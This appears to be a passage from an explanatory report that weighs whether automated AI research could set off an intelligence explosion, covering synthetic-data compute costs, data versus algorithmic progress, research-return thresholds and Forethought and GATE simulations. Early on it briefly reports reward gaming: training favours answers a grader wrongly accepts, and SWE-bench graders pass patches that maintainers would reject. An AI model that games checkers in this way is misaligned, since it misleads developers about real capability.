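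Training also makes the errors more common, because it rewards any answer that the checker wrongly accepts. Reed points to SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software bugs. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A model could keep raising its score on such a test without getting much better at writing code people want to use.

A model can practise fewer times when its results are slow to check. Self-driving cars learned partly by a method similar to AlphaZero's. Their development has still taken decades, because each new version needs careful trials on real roads. In biology, real-world feedback can also be noisy and expensive, as Chan and colleagues note.

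Some AI research tasks are easier to check than others. Agents can quickly test whether new code runs faster, but they need much longer to learn whether a research direction was worthwhile, and one result gives little evidence of whether the choice was wise or lucky.

### A data shortage becomes a demand for chips

To generate one token, a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* operations, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training on a token takes about 6*N*, because the computer also has to work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. If a company keeps one answer in *k*, and the model that generates the answers is the same size as the one in training, then

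$$\frac{\text{cost of making the data}}{\text{cost of training on it}}=\frac{2Nk}{6N}=\frac{k}{3}$$

If only one answer in eight is kept, generating the data takes about 2.7 times as much compute as training on it. Generating and training together take about 3.7 times as much compute as training on the same amount of existing text.

| Way of making the data | Cost relative to training on it |
|---|---|
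| Rewrite pages with a model a tenth of the size | 0.07 |
| Keep every answer | 0.33 |
| Keep one answer in 8 | 2.7 |
| Keep one in 8, with an equally large model as judge | 5.3 |
| Keep one in 100 | 33 |

The first row includes the computation needed to read the original page. The other rows leave out the computation needed to run environments, which can be large for agents that use whole computer systems. Operation counts also understate the time needed, because chips usually run well below full speed when they generate text. On the other hand, a company can reuse good examples for several models, and reinforcement learning can make some use of failed attempts.

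A large developer has enough compute to generate and check its own training data. Final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Generating all the data for those runs, and keeping one answer in eight, would have taken another 27%. Transformer reports guesses that companies use around 20% of their compute to generate data. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, again keeping one answer in eight, it could produce 300 trillion checked tokens, as many as the usable stock of human text, in about eight months, but it would have to stop all its other work.

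Quantity is therefore not the main obstacle. The compute needed to find each correct example rises steeply when a model rarely succeeds. If only one attempt in 10,000 is right, finding a correct example takes more than 3,000 times as much compute as training on it. If the model never succeeds, more sampling doesn't help. Verified data is most useful for problems at the edge of what a model can do, so a developer needs a steady supply of hard problems that the model can sometimes solve.

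### Was past progress mostly better data?

Researchers usually call any improvement that more computing doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of it has come from better data. He points out that the Chinese model Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, despite having nearly the same design. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions.

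Millidge compares the difference to the one between a child raised in the jungle and a child drilled from birth for a particular exam. Companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write problems and show their reasoning. In 2025 he estimated that two of the largest suppliers of this data each earned about $1 billion a year. He therefore expected somewhat slower progress towards human-level AI, reasoning that if models still need experts to cover each skill in such detail, they lack the general ability to learn that would let them improve quickly by themselves.

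He offered this as a view from experience and proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of computing. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a similar experiment with public models and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, better data cut the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of only about 15, far less than the 44 that multiplying the two would give, so better designs added little once the data was good.

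The experiment supports Millidge for small models, but it may overstate the importance of data for large ones, which have more capacity to learn from messier text. Many changes in model design also help mainly by keeping very large runs from failing, a benefit that a small experiment can't show. The score came from ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Gundlach and colleagues traced most past gains to changes that pay off in larger runs, but they did not test better data, so the two results are hard to compare.

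Most of the datasets in the experiment were also different selections from the same web archive, and better filtering can't keep producing large gains from a fixed archive. Cunningham and colleagues cite Millidge among those who think a shortage of good data could hold AI back. On the other side, they cite Ho and colleagues, who argue that most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same data.

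Data work may also be easy to automate. The experimenters credit Ryan Greenblatt with pointing out that many past improvements came from trying different selections of text and measuring the results. AI agents are good at that kind of research, so progress through data could speed up once AI takes over this work, at least until the good selections run out.

### Davidson's case that data will slow an explosion but not stop it

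Tom Davidson makes the fullest argument for this view in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He sees no serious problem with the quantity of data, because companies with a fixed stock of chips could not train on ever larger datasets even if they had them, and they can reuse the same data across many experiments.

Davidson takes the quality of data more seriously. Companies now improve it by extracting what people already know. They filter out bad pages, pay experts to demonstrate their work and build environments from software that people wrote. He calls the best data they can get this way the *human-quality ceiling*. To go beyond it, AI systems would have to create demonstrations better than any expert's, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time, and design tasks that no person has completed. He thinks this is possible because checking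 a solution is often easier than finding it, but expects it to be harder and use more computing than current methods.

His other concern is that new research techniques will arrive without a body of human writing about them. Today's models understand the transformer thanks to millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. The original paper alone would have taught them much less, because language models are trained on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. If AIs doing research replaced the transformer with a better design, they might be worse at working with it than with the transformer.

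Davidson calls this a *paradigm tax*. AI systems could write the missing tutorials and practise with the new technique in thousands of parallel copies, but that takes time and chips. He expects the tax to disappear late in the explosion, once models can learn from as few examples as people do.

Davidson argues that neither data problem stops progress from accelerating, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step take 50% longer, the steps take six months and one and a half months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion.

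He is less confident about the period before it begins. If skills learned in one environment don't carry over well to others, companies may have to build data for most parts of AI research before they can automate it, which could cause a significant delay.

### The case for lasting dependence on people

Reed doubts that AI systems in a data centre can become good at most things without practising them in the world. He argues that programming is unusual because programmers have left the work itself on the internet, as code. For most jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of how people do the work. He compares training on such text to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. A model that learns more from each example would still need relevant examples.

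Reed thinks simulations don't solve this, because building one requires knowing what success looks like. Only customers can show whether a new product is worth buying, and they may not know until they see it. He therefore expects AI to become superhuman in most fields only as companies use it there and collect data from the results.

Davidson replies that a method of learning can carry over to new fields even when a trained model does not. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. If AI researchers found a method that learned as efficiently as people, it would need little data from each new job. A thousand people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience.

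Reed expects such efforts to go more slowly. He told Transformer that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and explained each step, it would take months to gather enough data to begin. He expected the first attempt to fail, and engineers would then have to work out how to use the recordings. McIntyre also thinks recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for today's methods.

This disagreement is mostly about how soon AI could do other people's jobs, which matters less for the research loop. An AI company already owns the records of its own research and can run new experiments whenever it has chips to spare. But Reed says AI research also depends on skills that are hard to record, such as managing huge computer clusters, coordinating many projects and judging which ideas are promising. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised the related objection that, if good judgement has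 to keep up with a fast-changing field, models may have to learn as efficiently as people before an explosion can start. Davidson expects them to reach that point during one.

### Is a constant handicap a safe assumption?

Davidson's conclusion depends on data problems adding the same proportion of extra work to every step. In Chan and colleagues' example, the pace of progress rises tenfold in 17 months. If every step takes 50% more work, that rise takes about 25 months. But if the extra work grows by 20% with each doubling of software efficiency, progress is little more than twice as fast after nine doublings, instead of more than ten times as fast. If it grows by 31%, progress doesn't accelerate at all. With Tadepalli's lower estimate of *r*, growth of about 5% is enough to stop the acceleration.

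The handicap could grow as problems get harder, because a model may need more attempts for each success and checkers may accept more wrong answers for each right one. The paradigm tax could also rise for a while, because the first new technique would probably resemble methods that people have written about, while the fifth might have almost nothing in common with them. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* observes more broadly that each further task is becoming more expensive to solve.

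It could also shrink, because better models succeed more often and write better tests, and more efficient software reduces the compute each attempt needs. Davidson describes a scenario in which the ceiling helps progress accelerate. If data has been getting gradually harder to improve as it approaches human quality, that has already slowed past progress, and the slowdown would end once AI passed the ceiling. He finds this less likely than a single step up in difficulty.

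A larger problem is that the estimates of *r* may include gains that can't be repeated. Suppose two thirds of past efficiency gains came from better data, roughly the share in the experiment on Patel's website when measured on a logarithmic scale. If half of those data gains came from human knowledge that can't be extracted twice, and nothing replaced them, efficiency would grow a third more slowly for the same growth in effort. *r* would fall by the same proportion, from 1.4 to 0.93, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up.

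Davidson accepts this reasoning for algorithms that help only in larger training runs, and says this limit could prevent an explosion. He treats data differently because he expects AI to keep improving it with more work. That distinction is sound if AI-made data fully replaces human data. If it replaces only part, the shortfall lowers *r* rather than acting as a constant handicap.

So far the evidence favours Davidson's view in fields where answers can be checked reliably. Progress at Anthropic has sped up while companies were already buying data from leading experts, and it has been strongest in programming and mathematics. But those experts are still supplying problems, so this evidence doesn't show what would happen without them. In research judgement, where feedback is slow and agents still do poorly, it is much less safe to assume that the handicap stays constant.

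## What do models that combine the limits conclude?

Most of the limits on the loop either lower *r* or weaken the link between better software and more research. Economists have tried to combine several of these limits in one model. The model from Cunningham and colleagues is the most useful for judging where AI research stands now, because anyone with data on current systems can check them against its threshold.

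### A threshold for the loop

The condition multiplies three elasticities, each the percentage change in one quantity when another rises 1%. *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *Ȧ* the rate at which research adds to it, and *C* the capability of AI systems. *R* is total research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments. Efficiency keeps accelerating if

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

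The fraction is the return to research, *r*. The middle factor is how much research effort rises when AI systems become more capable, and the last is how much more capable they become when algorithms improve.

The simple model uses only *r*. It assumes that AI does all the research and that each doubling of efficiency doubles research effort, so the last two factors multiply to 1. While people still do much of the work, that product can be well below 1, so the loop can fall short even if *r* is above 1.

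### What one point of capability has to be worth

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across past models, doubling the training compute raised the score by about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 for the last factor. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount.

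The middle factor then has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To see why, suppose better algorithms triple efficiency, which adds about seven points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, compounded continuously, effort also triples. That is just enough for the next tripling of efficiency to take no longer than the last.

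The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. That is about 9% per point, compounded, so the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be. Tripling efficiency would raise research effort only 1.9-fold, and the next tripling would take longer.

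### How solid are these numbers?

The return to research is so uncertain that the conclusion could reverse. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% a point, which the reported gain exceeds. If efficiency rises only 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for pre-training at frontier scale, the threshold is 18%. They also left out the recent surge in inference compute for research. Including it would raise the growth rate of research effort and so lower the return, unless efficiency growth has sped up to match.

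The 6.5 figure is the best measured of the three, but it depends on the assumption that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable. If better algorithms give their full benefit only in larger training runs, efficiency gains on a fixed stock of chips add less capability. If those gains added half as much, the threshold would double to 31%.

The 9% is the least reliable number because it assumes a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that gain is very likely too high, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Even a real fourfold gain would apply only to labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share measures how much labour contributes to total effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% a point instead of 9%.

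The same factor can also be estimated from spending. Older research on trading training compute for inference compute suggests that one ECI point is worth as much as 15–30% more AI researchers. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, one point raises total research effort by that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, which no company publishes. Even at 30%, a company would have to spend about half its research budget this way to reach the threshold. At 15%, spending the whole budget would fall just short.

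### Has the loop crossed the threshold since?

An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points made staff 1.2 times as productive and the next eight brought the total to four times, each of the later points would have added about 15%, almost exactly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of increase because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues, also writing in September, concluded that gains had not reached the threshold but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

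METR's later estimate for Anthropic allows a check that does not rely on staff reports. METR attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up of progress to AI. If progress is proportional to research effort, effort grew by about 3% for each of the 16 points. If the whole speed-up came from software, which had accounted for only half of earlier progress, the figure is about 5%. Duplicated work could raise it to 11% if doubling effort makes software progress only 1.4 times as fast.

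All three figures are below 15%, but they too are averages, and METR thinks AI's contribution has grown. The loop has probably not crossed the threshold on average since early 2025, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether it has with the latest models.

A company can't tell from the speed of progress alone whether its self-improvement loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration. In Burtsev's model, more chips or staff can make progress fast even when the loop is too weak. A loop that has just become strong enough may also look like ordinary growth at first. To tell the difference, the company would have to measure how much each new model raises research productivity and how much harder the next improvement has become.

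### Acceleration in only some kinds of work

Cunningham and colleagues warn that acceleration could be confined to the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms, which are all the loop needs. An AI system could rapidly get better at shortening training runs while hardly improving at running a company or treating patients. They consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration across all capabilities, and expect it where results are easy to check, as in programming and mathematics.

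Narrow progress could still spread to other fields. For example, a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would help it in fields where data is scarce. Until something like that happens, a forecast that AI research will be automated doesn't imply the kind of AI that AI 2027 describes, which surpasses people at everything.

The other warning is that acceleration may come in spurts. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute to 55% of the original. Making it ten times as efficient again cuts the total only to 50.5%, because the process already accounts for so little of it.

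The feedback weakens in the same proportion. If its strength starts at 1.5, it falls to 1 once AI has doubled the efficiency of the process it can improve. Acceleration then stops unless AI learns to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues consider such spurts likely, because AI will very probably be better at some parts of model training than at others.

Burtsev reaches a similar result by assuming that a research approach has a limit and that progress gets harder near it. In his main example, research is twice as hard halfway to the limit as it was at the start, and five times as hard 80% of the way there. If the loop starts with 2.5 times the strength it needs and the help from AI stays constant, it becomes too weak after 60% of the way. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start another spurt.

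### A simulation with chips held fixed

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether acceleration can sustain itself. In a 2025 simulation for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate how much progress would follow if AI took over all the research. They replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and hold compute constant from then on.

| Setting | Low | Median | High |
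|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress at the start | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of pace from doubling the number of researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Each doubling of software reduces *r* by a fixed amount, so that it reaches zero when software can't improve any further. Progress can therefore speed up at first and slow down later. Drawing the settings at random many times gave these odds:

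| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of total AI progress, which normally includes growth in compute, but in the simulation all of the progress comes from software. Forethought assumes that software accounted for half of recent progress, so three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software improvements. It roughly estimates about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median AI 2027 scenario.

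Estimating how far software can improve before it reaches its limits involves the most guesswork. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to do all the research takes 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train. A common estimate is that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so matching human learning would improve efficiency about 10,000-fold, with a range from 100-fold to a million-fold.

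Davidson and Houlden then estimated how far AI could surpass human learning. A brain has an enormous number of connections but gets only one lifetime of experience, most of it irrelevant to any given job. Its signals are slow, and people have to coordinate through language. Multiplying such factors gave a further 10<sup>4</sup>- to 10<sup>14</sup>-fold improvement. They thought the top of that range was extremely high and lowered it to 10<sup>10</sup>, partly because they might have counted some gains twice. The largest improvement they found in past data was about 100-fold in three years, for models like GPT-2.

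Their median for *r* also depends on several judgements. They started from 1.4 for computer vision and raised it to about 4 to include post-training and the extra value of more capable models. They then cut it to 1.2 to account for fixed compute, algorithms that work only at larger sizes, and returns that worsen over time. These adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1, so the simulation can't give strong evidence that progress would keep accelerating.

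### Tightening one limit at a time

With every setting at its median, Forethought's equations give about 4.4 years of progress in the first year. Software improves fastest after about five months, at nearly 11 times its old pace, and then slows down. The table shows how first-year progress changes when one limit gets tighter.

| Change to the median case | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|
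| None | 4.4 |
| Each new model needs retraining | 4.4 |
| Limits of software 6 years away instead of 11 | 3.4 |
| *r* of 0.6 instead of 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Speed-up at the start of 2 instead of 8 | 1.1 |
| *r* of 0.6 and a speed-up of 2 | 0.7 |

In the last row, progress is slower than it is today, even though AI does all the research. The supply of chips has stopped growing, which removes half of the usual progress, and the extra research labour doesn't make up for that loss.

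The initial speed-up matters most. Davidson and Houlden based it mainly on small surveys of AI researchers and a simple formula, which gave figures from 10 to 28, and chose a lower median to be cautious. They assume that labour and compute can partly replace each other, so more labour always helps. If the two were complements, or if only a limited number of AI researchers could work usefully at once, as Trammell argues, the speed-up could be much closer to 2.

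Retraining makes almost no difference in the median case because research speeds up so gradually. At first, software has to double about 20 times before research goes twice as fast, so using one more doubling to shorten training runs changes little. The simulation's initial speed-up also already includes the effect of training time at the start, so if 100-day runs held research back from the beginning, the relevant row would be the one with a speed-up of 2.

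When Forethought tried a version in which AI gradually speeds up research before taking it over, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to about 32%. That version starts from less advanced software, so it also used a higher *r* and more distant limits. The increase therefore doesn't show that a gradual start makes an explosion more likely.

### When AI pays for its own chips

Holding chips fixed leaves out the loop in which better AI earns money that buys more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, so chips bought with AI's earnings no longer count as an outside input. They add up the strength of the research loop, the effect of revenue on training compute and data, and the effect of revenue on research compute. Acceleration sustains itself if the total is above 1.

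In a rough calculation for one company, the research loop supplies 0.56 of the total with the 9% figure. For the economic loops to supply the rest, each ECI point has to raise the company's budget by about 4%, assuming compute makes up two thirds of research spending and ignoring data. With the lower figure of 3% for the research loop, each point has to raise the budget by about 7%.

Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in a year. Even if its models gained 30 points in that time, revenue rose about 8% per point, so the company's combined loops may already be strong enough to meet the condition. But some of that revenue came from new products and from customers learning to use AI, not from better models. The condition also assumes that a company's stocks of compute and data grow in proportion to its spending, which a shortage of chips could prevent.

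For the world economy, the loop is still very weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by only 0.8% over the next three years.

### Software, hardware and the economy together

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models many kinds of research that help one another. Better software helps engineers design chips, better chips let companies run more AI researchers, and higher output pays for more research on both software and chips. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

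Two feedback loops that are each too weak to pass this test alone can pass it together. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of software progress by 0.6% and the rate of hardware progress by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in hardware raises the rate of hardware progress by 0.6% and the rate of software progress by 0.5%. Neither field can sustain acceleration by itself, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, each one's rate of progress rises by 1.1%, so growth speeds up. With more fields, the test uses the dominant eigenvalue of a table of all these effects, a single number that measures their combined strength.

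Burtsev applies similar mathematics to companies. Two developers whose own loops have a strength of 0.8 would cross the threshold together if each gained another 0.3 from the other's discoveries. Someone measuring only one company could therefore miss acceleration across the industry.

In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth reaches a singularity, meaning it becomes infinite on paper, within six years. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't prevent this if AI takes them over fast enough. That condition is hard to meet, because much of the work outside software involves machines, buildings and experiments.

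Six years is also about as long as TSMC needs to bring a new manufacturing process to high-volume production, so most hardware gains in that time would probably have to come from better chip designs.

An earlier explanation from Forethought, based on work by two of the same economists, puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration at about 50% for software alone, about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for making more chips. The two loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest, because they depend on factories. An explosion within months would therefore have to rely on software, the least certain of the three.

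### How much would it be worth investing?

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how investment, computing power and the wider economy affect one another. In the model, society spends money on chips and on research into hardware and software. This spending increases effective compute, which lets AI take over more jobs, and the extra output pays for further investment.

The model includes several physical limits as costs or ceilings. Buying twice as much computing power in a year costs more than twice as much, because suppliers struggle to expand quickly. Chips wear out, waste heat limits the total amount of computing, and neither hardware nor software can improve forever. Companies can compensate for a smaller training run by using more computing power each time they run the trained AI (inference), but only up to a point. In one example, 100 times as much inference has the same effect as a training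 run ten times larger.

Even with these limits, the best level of AI investment for 2025 in the model is $25 trillion, according to Epoch AI. That is about 25 times what the industry now spends in a year. The main reason is that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to AI under full automation. In the default scenario, world output grows 23% in 2027.

Investment on that scale did not happen, so the default scenario no longer matched events even before 2026. It assumes a planner who invests for the benefit of the whole economy and knows how much computing power automation will require. Real investors don't know this and may not receive most of the benefits. The model can optionally include this uncertainty, which should lower investment. GATE is therefore better evidence of what AI investment could be worth if automation works than of how fast companies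 will build.

GATE's simplifications also matter for the research loop. It treats training as a continuous process, so it ignores the delay before a training run finishes and a new model is available. It has no explicit limits from electricity or chip factories, and it leaves out data, which Epoch AI acknowledges could make its timelines too optimistic. Forethought's simulation also has no separate data limit, and Cunningham and colleagues include data in their equations but have no figures for it.

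| Model | Inputs held fixed | Limits included | Result | Depends most on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, main calibration | Human researchers, chips | Harder ideas; people's remaining tasks, through the measured gain | Loop at a little over half the strength it needs | Gain in research effort from each ECI point |
| Forethought | Chips | Harder ideas, duplicated work, limits of software | About 60% chance of 3 years' progress in one; 20% for 10 years' | Speed-up at the start; *r* |
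| Davidson and colleagues | None of software, hardware or research funding | Harder ideas, tasks AI can't do | Singularity within six years in a simple simulation | How fast automation spreads beyond software |
| *GATE* | Technology outside AI | Cost of rapid expansion, chip wear, heat, limits of hardware and software | Best investment for 2025: $25 trillion | A planner who knows what automation will take |
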